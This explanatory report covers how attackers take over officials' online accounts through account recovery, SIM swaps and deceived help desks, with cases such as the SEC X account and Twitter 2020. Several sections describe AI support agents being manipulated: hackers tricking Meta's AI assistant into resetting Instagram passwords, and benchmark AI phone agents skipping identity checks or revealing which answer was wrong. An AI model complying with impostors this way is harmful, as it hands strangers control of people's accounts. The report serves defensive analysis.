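# AI customer-service agents and the takeover of officials' accounts

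## How does account recovery work, and what changes when an AI agent runs it?

Account recovery restores access to an online account for someone who can no longer sign in the normal way, usually because they forgot their password or lost their phone. Almost every service with user accounts offers it. An impostor who gets through recovery can take over the account of a mayor, a minister or a government department without ever needing the password.

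Automated web forms have long handled account recovery, with support workers (a company's help-desk employees and contractors) taking the difficult cases. Companies are now adding AI support agents, which are customer-service programs built on language models that can act on accounts as well as answer questions. Some can reset passwords and change an account's contact details.

### One recovery from start to finish

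Suppose a city councillor forgets the password to a social media account. She clicks "forgot password" and types her username. So far she has only claimed to own the account, which anyone could do because her username is public.

The service has meanwhile received information that she did not type, including her internet address, which gives a rough location, and some details of her browser. Büttner, Pedersen and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?*, worked out how large services use this information. The service compares it with its record of her earlier sign-ins and calculates a risk score. If the score is low, recovery goes ahead. A middling score brings an extra step, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop automated programs) or a question about the account. A high score can end the attempt, although services have to be careful with that because real owners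 also travel and buy new laptops. In tests between 2021 and 2023, the researchers found risk checks at Google, Amazon and LinkedIn but none at Dropbox or the games shop GOG. At Amazon and LinkedIn the only extra step was a CAPTCHA, which does little against a person targeting a particular victim.

Then the councillor has to back up her claim. Most often the service sends a link or short code to an email address or phone number she registered earlier, and she shows that the account is hers by opening the message. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the sign-in standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), limit codes sent by text message to ten minutes and codes sent by email to 24 hours. She might instead use a backup code she printed in advance, or get a code from a friend she named as a recovery contact. Some companies check identity more directly. LinkedIn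 accepted copies of government identity documents when Büttner and colleagues tested it, and Meta announced in December 2025, in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram*, that it would take an optional selfie video.

Once the evidence checks out, she chooses a new password. Finally, the service notifies the owner. NIST requires this notice after every recovery, with instructions for anyone who did not ask for the reset. A notice is more useful when the owner has time to act on it, and Google built in a delay in one case that Büttner and colleagues tested. A user who could prove control of the phone, but not of the mailbox, could register a new email address. Google waited 48 hours before sending the reset link there and alerted the owner in the meantime. Google did not offer this option from an unfamiliar browser.

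### Why recovery is often the weaker way in

Many people protect their accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone app or a security key (a small device that plugs into the computer). This protects an account less than it seems to if the account can be recovered with less proof.

Büttner and Gruschka (2024), in *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings*, put this as a small calculation. They rate each proof: a password is low, a text-message code medium, a security key high. Where a route demands several proofs together, it earns the highest of their ratings, since an intruder has to beat every one. Where an account has several alternative routes, it earns the lowest, since an intruder will take the easiest. An account with a password and a security key, plus recovery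 through a poorly protected mailbox, therefore comes out as

min( max(low, high), low ) = low

and the security key makes no difference to the score.

They then surveyed 94 Google users in January 2023. Of these, 68% had a second factor switched on and 80% had a recovery email address, but none of their accounts scored high for security. That result depends on the researchers' decision to score every recovery mailbox as low because they could not inspect any of them. A mailbox with its own security key should score higher. Whatever the mailbox's score, an account is never safer than a mailbox that can reset it.

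Designers know that recovery should not be easier to defeat than sign-in, and *Comparative Analysis and Framework Evaluating Mimicry-Resistant and Invisible Web Authentication Schemes* (2017) lists this as a requirement. Services break the rule because strict recovery can lock out legitimate users. In the survey, 10 of the 94 Google users and 17 of 91 Apple users could have lost their accounts by losing a single thing, nearly always their phone. According to IDPro, a professional body for digital identity specialists, a Reddit user who loses the password, the second-factor devices and the backup codes loses the account for good. Most companies would rather not tell a customer that the account is gone, and helping people one at a time costs money. NIST partly blames the cost of call centres for the use of cheap and less secure backup methods, and calls recovery "the weak point" in many sign-in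 systems.

A reset code proves only that somebody can read the mailbox or phone it went to, so whoever controls the recovery email or phone number controls the account. An intruder can get that control by breaking into the mailbox or by a SIM swap, in which the phone company moves the victim's number to the intruder's SIM card. An intruder can also leave the owner's mailbox and phone alone and get the service to replace the email address on file, so that the next reset code goes to the intruder. Changing that address is about the most dangerous thing a stranger can ask a help desk to do, though the request sounds routine.

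### What an AI support agent is

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes an agent as a model combined with instructions and tools. The language model reads the customer's messages and picks the next step. The instructions, written in ordinary prose, specify what the program should and should not do. The tools are functions in conventional software that the model can call, for instance to fetch an account record, send a reset link or overwrite a phone number. A simple chatbot that produces replies but does not control the workflow is not an agent in this sense.

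*TOD-ProcBench* (2025), a test of how well language models follow support procedures, includes instructions for changing a customer's phone number. The program finds the account by full name or account ID, then asks for two or three other details, chosen from postcode, PIN, username, password, email address and earlier order number. If the answers match, it saves the new number. These checks might be enough for an ordinary customer of an online shop, but a public official's username is public, and their email address and postcode are often easy to find. Those three details could be enough to pass. Security questions fell out of favour for a similar reason. *SoK* (2024), a research review, describes repeated findings that people close to the account owner could guess the answers.

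What an impostor gains by fooling the program depends on whether its tools let it do no more than answer questions, or also let it start a process or complete a change.

An AI support agent that can only answer questions will tell an impostor nothing beyond what the help centre already publishes, such as where the reset page is. An agent that can start a reset can send the standard message to the address already on file. The real owner then gets a puzzling email, but the impostor can't finish the reset without access to the owner's mailbox. An agent that can complete a change can set a new password or contact address itself. The conversation then serves as the proof of ownership, so anyone who persuades the agent can take over the account.

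Companies have a commercial reason to let AI agents complete account changes. Meta promoted its AI support assistant by contrasting it with help centres that "just point you to articles". Whittaker (2026) reported in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* that hackers tricked the assistant into resetting passwords on accounts without two-factor authentication. OpenAI's guide recommends rating the risk of each tool by factors such as whether it can write as well as read and how easily someone can reverse the result. Changing a contact address is risky on both counts, because it requires write access and is hard to reverse once the owner has lost the usual means of proving ownership.

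### What changes when the program decides

A human support worker with the same tools as an AI agent has the same power and the same list of questions to ask. Replacing the worker with a program makes some attacks harder, since a program never skips a step because the shift is ending or the caller is crying. But the program is available at any hour, and Meta quotes replies in under five seconds, so an impostor loses very little by a failed attempt. Every customer also deals with the same program, so a trick that works once will probably work on other accounts until someone fixes it. An AI agent differs more from a web form, which only accepts or rejects a code, because a language model has to interpret whatever a stranger writes. Computer scientists have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program with legitimate powers that someone without those powers can steer.

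Two experiments from the simulation company Veris AI suggest that much depends on where the identity check sits. One of them, *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), tested eleven AI phone agents on the card-services line of a fictional bank, over 3,300 simulated calls. The agents' written instructions required them to obtain the card's last four digits, a name, and an address or phone number before sharing or changing anything, but the agents could open the customer's record to compare the answers. They passed all 33 calls in which the caller used a branch-manager story to avoid the check, and 29 of 33 in which the caller claimed to have already completed it. They passed only 13 of 33 when callers tried to find out which of their answers was wrong. Even if an agent refuses the request, revealing which detail was wrong lets an impostor know what to look up before calling again.

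Two months later Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *VAmoS Part Deux*, tested a design in which separate software, rather than the model, compared the caller's details with the record. On a simulated utility's billing line, the software returned only whether the details matched, locked after three failures and blocked every account tool until there was a match. The agents kept to the restriction in 99.0% of graded calls. The two sets of calls differ too much to compare directly, and the 99.0% includes calls in which nobody passed the check, as long as the agent touched and disclosed nothing. The figure also doesn't measure protection against impostors who have the account number, the right name and the postcode, because those details are enough to pass the check.

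### Takeover, lookalikes and cloned voices

Account takeover means gaining control of another person's real account. People often confuse it with frauds that leave the real account alone, such as lookalike accounts and cloned voices. A lookalike account is a new account with the official's name and photograph. A cloned voice is an AI-generated imitation, which may arrive as a voice message from a number the official has never used. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) describes impostors who, since at least 2023, have sent texts and AI-generated voice messages in the names of White House, Cabinet and congressional figures, and then moved the conversation to an encrypted app such as Signal. The FBI advises recipients to verify any new number through a platform they have already confirmed.

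Advice to rely on a confirmed platform can fail after a takeover, because the intruder may control that platform. The intruder also gains the account's history. In March 2026 the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, warned in *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026) that a campaign had broken into thousands of individual messaging accounts. Current and former US officials were among the targets. The intruders could read messages and contact lists and send messages as the owner. They got in by posing as the app's automated support and asking for codes, or by persuading the owner to link an extra device, which gave them access while the owner stayed signed in.

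Impersonation is often a step towards takeover. In an earlier warning, from May 2025, the FBI described impostors who posed as senior officials to build rapport with other officials before getting into their personal accounts. All of these schemes need the victim to make a mistake, but in a takeover through recovery, an official who shares no codes and clicks no links can still lose the account because the service accepts someone else as its owner.

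### Which accounts count as official

An official account here means any online account belonging to a public official or public body, including personal and dormant accounts that the public takes as theirs. Who readers think is speaking matters more than the label on the profile. *Hackers Gained Access to Instagram Accounts by Tricking Meta AI* (Cawley, 2026) lists Barack Obama's account among those affected, more than nine years after he left the presidency.

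Personal accounts tend to have weaker protection because only the owner is responsible for securing them. A ministry can require security keys on the accounts it runs, but a minister's own account has whatever settings the minister once chose. About a third of the Google users Büttner and Gruschka surveyed had no second factor.

The recovery address on a dormant account may also be one the owner no longer reads, though nobody seems to have counted how many officials' accounts have this problem. *SoK* gives the example of a person who lists a university or company mailbox and later leaves, and officials often leave their posts. The notice that should alert the owner to a reset may go to the same abandoned mailbox. A service that judges risk by comparing a request with earlier sign-ins will have no recent ones to use.

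## How have SIM swaps been used against officials?

A SIM swap gives an impostor control of someone else's phone number, and so access to any account that the owner can reset by text message. In January 2024 a man with a forged identity card carried out a SIM swap that helped intruders take over the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's financial markets. They posted a false announcement, and the price of Bitcoin jumped. The fraud depended on deceiving a shop employee, who had the same sort of power over customers' accounts that companies now give to AI support agents.

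### How a phone number changes hands

A SIM card is a small chip that identifies a subscriber to the mobile network. The phone company records which card goes with which number and routes calls and texts accordingly. Customers lose and break their phones, so shops and call centres routinely move numbers to new cards. In a SIM swap, an impostor poses as one of these customers.

The attacker first finds out which phone number is linked to the account and gathers enough personal information to impersonate the account's owner. Data brokers can supply addresses and dates of birth, and officials' numbers are not always hard to find. Politico reported in August 2026 that the personal mobile numbers of three British ministers were online, according to Cretalive's *Politico* (2026), a Greek summary of the story.

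Next, someone at the phone company has to make the change. The attacker can call or visit a shop and claim that their phone is lost or faulty. Some criminals recruit the company's own staff instead. *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*, a Princeton University study by Lee, Kaiser and colleagues (2020), cites a 2018 Vice article on the practice. Asking callers stricter questions does not stop an employee who is taking part in the fraud.

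Once the change goes through, the victim's phone loses service and the attacker's phone receives the calls and texts. Lee and colleagues report that this takes at most two hours and is often instant. The attacker then requests a password reset from each linked service and enters the codes as they arrive. Any warning the service texts to the owner also goes to the attacker. The Justice Department's *Alabama Man Sentenced in Hack of SEC X Account* describes groups whose members share the codes, so the person who holds the phone need not be the one who breaks into the account.

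Port-out fraud gets the same result through a second phone company. Americans can keep their number when they change companies. The customer gives the new company the details of the old account, the new company requests the number, and the old company releases it after checking the request. An impostor with the right details can start the transfer without contacting the victim's phone company. Port-outs can take several days, which gives the owner longer to notice.

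A block on one kind of number transfer may not stop the other. In 2019 T-Mobile had an option called NOPORT that made port-outs harder, but it didn't cover SIM swaps and wasn't available to prepaid customers. In legal documents, "porting" sometimes means moving a number between two SIM cards at the same company, which is a SIM swap.

### The Princeton test of phone companies

Lee and colleagues tested how much an impostor needed to know to get a phone number moved to a new SIM card. They opened 50 prepaid accounts, ten at each of five US phone companies, and made calls and sent texts on each for at least a week to give it some history. Between May and July 2019, research assistants phoned customer service, said the SIM card seemed faulty, and asked to move the number to a new one.

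The assistants played a weak attacker, using only the victim's name and phone number and whatever an outsider could learn by calling the victim, luring the victim into a call or topping up the account. If they couldn't answer a question, they said they had forgotten or gave a wrong answer. They succeeded in 39 of the 50 calls.

| Phone company | Successful swaps (of 10) | How the callers got through |
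|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 | Last payment (8), recent calls (2) |
| T-Mobile | 10 | Recent calls (10) |
| Verizon | 10 | Recent calls (9), last payment (1) |
| Tracfone | 6 | Worker made the change without a correct answer (6) |
| US Mobile | 3 | Worker made the change without a correct answer (3) |

AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon all asked for a PIN first, which is a reasonable check, but when callers failed it, the support worker moved on to another question. One right answer was enough, no matter how many the caller had already got wrong. The later questions were also weak because an outsider could create the answers. Anyone can call a customer's phone and then know about a recent call, and most of the companies let anyone make a payment on a prepaid account.

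Callers couldn't answer any of the questions that Tracfone and US Mobile asked, and the nine successful SIM swaps there happened because workers went ahead anyway. Lee and colleagues concluded that the companies' systems let workers change an account without a successful check. An AI support agent with equally unrestricted tools could make the same mistake.

Workers also gave away information. One at AT&T let the caller keep guessing a date and indicated whether the guesses were getting closer. Several at US Mobile disclosed all or part of the customer's billing or email address before the caller had passed any check. The AI phone agents in *VAmoS Bench* had a similar weakness.

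A determined criminal would have known more than these callers and pushed harder, so the counts probably understate the danger to prepaid customers in 2019. They tell us less about officials, who are more likely to have a monthly contract. The researchers tested only three contract accounts, one each at AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon, and found very tentative signs of stricter checks. The study measured 50 calls by research assistants, and nobody knows the success rate of real attempts. But when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, began work on new rules in 2021, its acting chair cited the study as finding that four out of five SIM swap attempts in the United States succeed.

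In January 2020 T-Mobile told Lee and colleagues that it had stopped using call records to identify customers. Boing Boing's *Carriers ignore studies that show they suck at preventing SIM-swap attacks* (2020) reported that the other four carriers had not fixed their gaps, but the researchers, who had asked the companies to tell them of any changes, said some might have made them. In November 2023 the FCC adopted rules requiring phone companies to improve their checks, and Lee and colleagues note that it cited their research more than 50 times. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test, so it is hard to tell how the same callers would do today.

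### What a stolen number opens

Lee and colleagues also tested what an attacker could do with a stolen phone number. They signed up at 145 websites that offered text-message codes as a second factor and examined how each one handled sign-in and recovery. At 83 of them, an attacker with both the phone number and the password could get past the setup that the site recommended or required. At 17, users could end up with a setup that let an attacker in with the phone number alone, and 13 of those sites recommended that setup or made it the default.

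The 17 sites used text messages both to reset forgotten passwords and as the second factor at sign-in. An attacker who controlled the phone number could set a new password with one message and sign in with another. Both steps depend on the same SIM card, although the owner reasonably assumes that they are separate protections. NIST had already classed text-message codes as "restricted" in 2017 because of their known risks.

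The researchers reported the problem to all 17 companies in January 2020 and checked again 60 days later. Adobe, Snapchat and eBay had fixed it promptly. Nine sites were still vulnerable by default, including the payment services PayPal and Venmo, according to *Vulnerability reporting is dysfunctional* by Lee, Kaiser and colleagues. PayPal had closed the report, saying the phone companies needed to fix the problem. The researchers agreed that phone companies were to blame for losing the numbers, but held websites responsible for letting someone get into an account with just a phone number.

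On 30 August 2019, attackers took over the Twitter (now X) account of Jack Dorsey, the company's co-founder and chief executive, and posted racist and offensive messages to his more than four million followers for about 15 minutes. They did not need to reset his password, because Twitter let users post by text message and whoever held his phone number could post as him. A group calling itself the Chuckling Squad claimed responsibility, according to the BBC's *Twitter CEO and co-founder Jack Dorsey has account hacked*. Twitter blamed a "security oversight" by his mobile provider. It did not use the term SIM swap, but the security firm Sophos thought its statement pointed to one. Dorsey was not an official, but officials used the same service.

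### The SEC's X account

In early January 2024, traders were waiting for the SEC to decide whether to allow exchange-traded funds that hold Bitcoin. These funds would let people invest in Bitcoin through an ordinary brokerage account, and the decision was likely to move its price.

The SEC's account on X had been without two-factor authentication for six months when it was taken over. In July 2023, staff had trouble getting into the account and asked X's support desk to turn off the protection. X did, and the SEC did not turn it back on after staff regained access. The SEC (2024) disclosed this about two weeks after the takeover.

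The indictment in *United States of America v. Eric Council Jr* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2024) describes how the intruders took over the phone number linked to the account. On 9 January, one of them identified a person with authority over the line, whom the indictment calls C.L. Eric Council Jr., from Athens, Alabama, received C.L.'s personal details and a template for an identity card with C.L.'s name and Council's photo. He printed the card and took it to an AT&T shop in Huntsville, where he claimed to be an FBI employee who had broken his phone and needed a new SIM card. The shop gave him one tied to C.L.'s number.

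Council walked to a nearby Apple shop, bought an iPhone and put the SIM card in it. When the reset code from X arrived, he photographed it with his own phone and passed it on. He then drove to Birmingham, Alabama, and returned the iPhone for cash.

Another member of the group used the code to get into the account shortly after 4 p.m. Eastern time. At 4:11 the intruder posted, in the name of the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, that the agency had approved Bitcoin funds for listing on all national securities exchanges. About two minutes later the intruder posted only "$BTC", and soon deleted that second post. SEC staff warned the public from Gensler's account at 4:26 and posted a correction on the agency's account at 4:42. They believe the intruder lost access between 4:40 and 5:30.

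The price of Bitcoin rose by more than $1,000 after the false post and fell by more than $2,000 after the correction. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Statement on the SEC's Management and Performance Challenges* (2024) describes a brief rise of 2.5%. The SEC approved the funds the next day, and this timing probably helped people believe the post. Prosecutors said that the group aimed to manipulate the price, but did not say how much its members made by trading.

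X said that nobody had breached its systems and that the intruder had obtained the phone number through a third party. The SEC said the intruder had obtained it through the phone company, not the agency's own systems. Senators Ron Wyden and Cynthia Lummis called the SEC's security failings "inexcusable" in a letter published with *Wyden, Lummis Urge Investigation into Hack of SEC Social Media Account* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2024). The takeover required failures at all three organisations: an AT&T employee accepted a forged ID card, X let whoever held the phone number reset a federal agency's password, and the SEC had left the account without a second factor.

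Turning two-factor authentication back on might not have stopped the intruders, because a code sent by text would have gone to Council's iPhone along with the reset code. Austin Berglas of the security firm BlueVoyant said in SC Media's *SEC X/Twitter account hack* that codes from an authenticator app would probably have stopped them, because the app produces its codes on the owner's device and a SIM swap does not move them. The SEC has not specified which kind of two-factor authentication it used before July 2023.

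Lee and colleagues had recommended that phone companies let customers block changes by telephone and require a shop visit instead, but this would not have stopped Council, who went to a shop with a forged card. They also suggested a 24-hour delay, with a notice to the customer, for callers who had failed a check. Council's card passed, so a delay would have helped only if AT&T had applied it to every replacement.

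The FBI searched Council's home in June 2024 and found a fake identity card, the card printer and a laptop with templates for more cards. He had searched online for signs that the FBI was investigating him, and he later admitted trying to carry out more SIM swaps that month. FBI agents arrested him in October 2024, and he pleaded guilty in February 2025 to conspiracy to commit aggravated identity theft. In May 2025 Judge Amy Berman Jackson sentenced him to 14 months in prison and three years of supervised release, and ordered him to forfeit $50,000, about what he admitted receiving for SIM swaps. His partners had paid him in Bitcoin, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Man Sentenced to 14 Months*. Neither sentencing announcement named the person who wrote the false post.

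### What the FBI's figures miss

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 971 complaints of SIM swapping in 2025, with losses of $17.4 million. There were 982 complaints and $26.0 million in losses in 2024, and 1,075 complaints and $48.8 million in losses in 2023. From 2023 to 2025, complaints fell by about a tenth and losses by almost two thirds, so the average loss per complaint dropped from roughly $45,000 to $18,000.

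Phone companies may have become harder to fool, but the figures aren't enough to show that, because they include only cases that victims recognised and reported. The FBI also gives each complaint only one crime type, so someone who loses a number and then their savings might be counted under identity theft or personal data breach rather than SIM swapping. In 2025 the FBI counted about 4,700 complaints of account takeover, with losses of $359.7 million, in a category that centres on criminals who pose as a bank's support staff. Some of those cases may also have involved a stolen number. The FBI's definition of a SIM swap covers only tricks played on phone companies, so it is unclear where a case with a bribed employee belongs.

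The figures are even less useful for judging the risk to officials. The FBI breaks the complaints down by age and state but not by occupation, so it is impossible to tell how many victims held public office. It records losses in dollars, and a false statement from a mayor's account may cost the mayor nothing. In the SEC case, the people who lost money were Bitcoin traders whose own phones worked normally, so they would have had little reason to report a SIM swap. The Dorsey and SEC takeovers became public because the intruders posted to large audiences. An intruder who used an official's number only to read private messages would be much harder to notice.

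## How have attackers got past human support desks?

Like phone company staff, employees of the service that runs an account can give a stranger control of it, because they can reset its password. The IT help desk at the owner's workplace can usually do the same for work accounts. Attackers were deceiving these people long before companies had AI support agents. In 2009 and again in 2020, intruders gained access to Twitter's internal account tools, and false posts went out from Barack Obama's account.

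### Twitter in 2009

In January 2009 an intruder used an automated tool to try thousands of passwords on Twitter's sign-in page until one opened an administrator's account. The password was a common dictionary word in lower case. The intruder then reset several users' passwords and posted some of the new ones on a website, where other people obtained them.

According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, the intruders sent false messages from about nine Twitter accounts. One message, from the account of then President-elect Obama, offered his more than 150,000 followers a chance to win $500 in free petrol. CIO Insight's *FTC, Twitter Settle Account Hacking, Privacy Breach Case* gives Twitter's own, higher figures of 45 accounts accessed in January and false messages sent from more than two dozen.

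In another breach that April, a hacker got into a Twitter employee's personal email, found two similar passwords stored there in plain text, and used them to guess the employee's administrative password. The hacker could then access private information and protected posts across the whole service.

Neither intruder had to persuade anyone at Twitter, because one employee's password was enough to act on any user's account. The FTC faulted Twitter for not suspending administrative passwords after repeated wrong guesses, for letting staff sign in on the same page as the public, and for giving administrative tools to employees whose jobs did not require them.

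Twitter settled in June 2010, in the FTC's first such case against a social network. It did not admit breaking the law, but agreed that for 20 years it would not mislead users about its security, and that an independent auditor would assess its security programme every two years for ten years. The order still applied when attackers got into Twitter's account tools again in July 2020.

### Twitter in July 2020

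On the afternoon of 14 July 2020, callers phoned several Twitter employees, claiming to be from the company's IT department. They said they were following up a problem with the VPN, the software that staff used to reach internal systems from home. The story was believable because Twitter had recently switched to remote work and VPN trouble was common.

The callers directed each employee to a copy of the VPN sign-in page at a similar web address. TechTarget's *Twitter hackers posed as IT staff, used VPN issues as a lure* quotes an investigation by New York's Department of Financial Services on what happened next. As an employee typed a password into the copy, the callers entered it on the real site, which sent the employee a two-factor request. Some employees approved it.

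The first Twitter employee who gave the callers sign-in details could not use the account tools. The callers used those details to read internal web pages and find out who could, then phoned those people the next day. Four employees gave up their sign-in details in all (Cooley, 2020, *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release*). Roughly 24 hours after the first calls, the group was able to change the email address and password on Twitter accounts (SecurityWeek, *Twitter Hack*).

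The attackers first took over accounts with short usernames, which collectors will pay for, and then those of cryptocurrency companies. Next they posted from accounts with millions of followers, including those of Barack Obama, Joe Biden, Elon Musk and Apple. The posts promised to double any bitcoin that readers sent, and readers sent about $118,000 worth. The alleged leader was a 17-year-old from Tampa, Florida.

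The department's investigators found that the attackers targeted 130 accounts and changed the passwords of 45. Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020) adds that they posted from those 45, opened the private messages of up to 36 accounts and downloaded the stored data of seven. One of the 36 belonged to an elected official in the Netherlands. Twitter found no sign that the attackers had read the private messages of any other current or former elected official. The attackers used their access for a crude public scam, but the same access would have let someone read a politician's messages without posting anything.

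The department blamed weak controls and noted that Twitter had been without a chief information security officer since December 2019. It thought Twitter could have prevented the attack by issuing staff with security keys or by requiring a second employee to approve high-level actions, according to CPO Magazine's *July Twitter Hack Began With Stolen VPN Credentials*. A security key works only with the genuine site's address, so an employee deceived by a copy of the page cannot use it there. After the attack, Twitter restricted staff access to the tools and warned users that support would be slower.

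### Callers who pose as employees

The Twitter callers pretended to be the help desk, but other attackers phone a company's help desk pretending to be an employee. FBI and CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023) describes a criminal group of that name that targets large companies and the contractors who run their IT help desks. In a July 2025 update, issued with Canadian, Australian and British agencies, FBI and CISA (2025) explained that members get help-desk staff to reset an employee's password and move the employee's two-factor authentication to a device the caller controls. Okta, which sells sign-in software to companies, reported a similar sequence in *Help desks targeted in social engineering campaign targeting HR applications*. The callers it tracked got a new password, then added their own second factor.

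Investigators usually attribute an attack to Scattered Spider based on the methods used, so the group's involvement is often suspected rather than confirmed. Archie Norman, chairman of the British retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S), told members of Parliament that attackers never send a letter signed "Scattered Spider".

The most detailed public account of such calls comes from a lawsuit. In July 2025 Clorox, the American bleach maker, sued Cognizant, the IT contractor that had run its help desk for more than a decade, over a 2023 attack. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* reports Clorox's allegation that, since January 2023, its instructions had required help-desk workers to send callers to a verification tool called MyID, or to ask for the caller's username and manager's name if the tool was unavailable.

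On 11 August 2023, a caller asked a support worker for a new password for an employee's Okta account. The worker told the caller to connect to the VPN first. The caller had no VPN password either, and the worker agreed to reset both. Insurance Journal (2025) quotes a transcript in which a caller says "I don't have a password, so I can't connect", and the worker offers to provide one.

Next the caller said the employee's two-factor authentication was not working, and the worker reset that too. In further calls the same day, the caller got a second two-factor reset, another new Okta password, and a change to the phone number that received the employee's text-message codes. Clorox says nobody verified the caller's identity at any point. Nobody sent the emails that should have told the employee and the employee's manager about the reset.

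The caller then used the account to explore the network, picked out an employee in IT security, and got the help desk to reset that person's two-factor authentication as well. This second account had privileged access. Clorox says it discovered the intrusion after three hours, but it still had to take its systems offline and process orders by hand. It is claiming $380 million.

Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it "reasonably performed", and that Clorox's own security was inept. A California judge dismissed one claim, of intentional misrepresentation, but let most of the case go ahead, as Atkins (2026) reported in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*. The allegations are Clorox's own account, though it says it has recordings of the calls. According to CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network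 Credentials Without Authentication*, several news reports identified Scattered Spider as the suspected attacker.

Following the instructions might not have saved Clorox, because a prepared caller could probably have found out a username and a manager's name. Security questions didn't stop an attack on the Co-op, a British retailer, which its chief digital officer, Rob Elsey, described to MPs in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). In April 2025 someone posing as an employee answered several questions correctly and got the employee's account reset. The intruder began misusing the account about an hour later, and the Co-op's systems raised an alert within minutes. Staff kept the attackers from deploying ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays, but not from copying members' names, addresses and dates of birth.

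M&S has been less specific about its attack, which began eight days before the Co-op's. Norman told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that the attackers got in on 17 April through "sophisticated impersonation". He said the impostor posed as a specific person and had that person's details, and that the entry also involved a third party. He did not say what checks anyone made or what the impostor obtained. M&S realised on 19 April that intruders were in its systems, and estimated its lost profit at £300 million before insurance.

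M&S later replaced Tata Consultancy Services as the operator of its IT service desk. The change is weak evidence about how the attackers got in, because M&S said it had started the selection process in January, according to Retail Gazette's *M&S ends IT contract* (2025).

### Bribery at Coinbase

Criminals bribed support workers outside the United States who served Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, to copy customers' names, addresses, account data and images of government identity documents. Stricter identity checks would have made no difference, because the attackers had paid the people who did the checking. Insurance Journal's *Coinbase Says Bribed Workers Leaked Data to Hacker Seeking $20 Million* (2025) reports that the criminals planned to pose as Coinbase and talk customers into handing over their cryptocurrency. They also demanded a $20 million ransom from Coinbase,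 which refused to pay.

The workers already had permission to look up customers' records, so they only had to look up more of them than their work required. The breach affected 69,461 people, under 1% of users, according to Paganini's *Coinbase data breach impacted 69,461 individuals* (2025). Weiss and Roberts (2025) called it the biggest security incident in Coinbase's history, and the company estimated that it could cost up to $400 million. The workers reportedly earned less than $5,000 a year, according to the newsletter writer Molly White, so a bribe that was small to the criminals could have been worth months of pay. In December 2025 Coinbase's chief executive said that a former support worker had been arrested in India (Bloomberg, *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack*, 2025).

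The stolen records could also help an impostor get past other companies' support desks, which ask for the same kinds of personal details. Some accept a picture of an identity document.

### Why support workers let impostors in

Security questions fail when an impostor knows the answers, as happened at the Co-op. The Twitter callers used personal information about employees to sound genuine, and probably gathered it from LinkedIn and similar sites. Such information is even easier to find about public officials.

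Help desks exist to help people, and managers often judge them by how quickly they do it. Uren (2025) reports in *The West's Tepid China Deterrence Is Not Working* that Coveware, a ransomware response company, found that incentives to work quickly had helped attackers in several incidents at outsourced IT providers. Workers who doubt every caller annoy many colleagues and finish fewer calls. Most callers who say they are locked out are telling the truth, so a worker could believe them all for years without meeting an impostor.

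Uren thinks outsourcing makes this worse, since a company that hires a contractor to save money loses some control over how the work is done. Clorox's service-desk manager met Cognizant's managers every week to go over rules and updates, but if the allegations are right, the workers still skipped the checks. A contractor's employee is also less likely to recognise a caller's voice or know that the person the caller claims to be is on holiday. But the four people deceived in 2020 worked for Twitter itself, so moving a help desk in-house would not be enough to protect it.

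The damage a mistake did depended largely on what the support tools allowed. One deceived worker at Clorox's help desk could replace the password, the two-factor authentication and the phone number for codes, so three apparently separate protections depended on one person's judgement. Twitter's tools worked on the accounts of presidents and celebrities as easily as on anyone else's. Norman put the number of people working on M&S's systems at 50,000, any one of whom an attacker might fool. Among that many people, some will always be tired or new to the job, so limiting what each of them can do is more realistic than expecting nobody to be fooled.

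### What human staff do well

Several of the Twitter employees who received calls in 2020 didn't believe the callers and reported them to the company's fraud team. According to CPO Magazine, these reports first alerted Twitter to the attack, and by 8:41 p.m. on 15 July it had cut off the attackers' access, too late to protect the 45 accounts. The callers needed to convince only a few people, and one employee's suspicion doesn't protect the others unless they are warned in time. The Department of Financial Services did not say what the fraud team did with the reports.

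A second check by a person worked better. The attackers requested downloads of the stored data of 59 accounts but got only seven, because Twitter's staff followed up such requests by hand before releasing anything. The attackers controlled the account tools at the time, but could not use them to skip this check.

In the months before the ransom demand, Coinbase's security monitoring detected support workers looking at data without a business reason. The company fired them but had not yet connected the incidents to a single campaign. At the Co-op, software detected the misuse, but employees spent the next 12 to 24 hours locking accounts as the attackers moved around.

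Coveware and the security firm Mandiant recommend that help desks confirm identity before resetting a password or second factor. A worker can call the employee back on the number in the company's internal directory, or check government ID on camera or in person. Calling back removes much of the impostor's advantage because the call goes to the employee's phone, however convincing the impostor's story is. A SIM swap would defeat this check, though, and a forged document can defeat an ID check, as happened before the takeover of the SEC's account. Uren doubts that holding up an ID in a selfie will remain a reliable check now that criminals can buy deepfake services.

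All of these cases became public because an attacker got through. Failed attempts rarely make the news, and companies don't seem to publish how often they happen. The closest thing to a measured failure rate for human support comes from the Princeton calls to phone companies, in which 39 of 50 attempts succeeded. Those calls covered prepaid phone accounts in 2019, not corporate help desks or social media companies.

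## What happened when Meta's AI support assistant let strangers reset Instagram passwords?

In spring 2026, strangers used a support tool at Meta, Instagram's owner, to reset the passwords of other people's Instagram accounts. They did not have to deceive an employee, because the tool sent a reset link to whatever email address they supplied. Meta said 20,225 people were affected. In 2020, attackers who deceived Twitter employees changed the passwords of 45 accounts.

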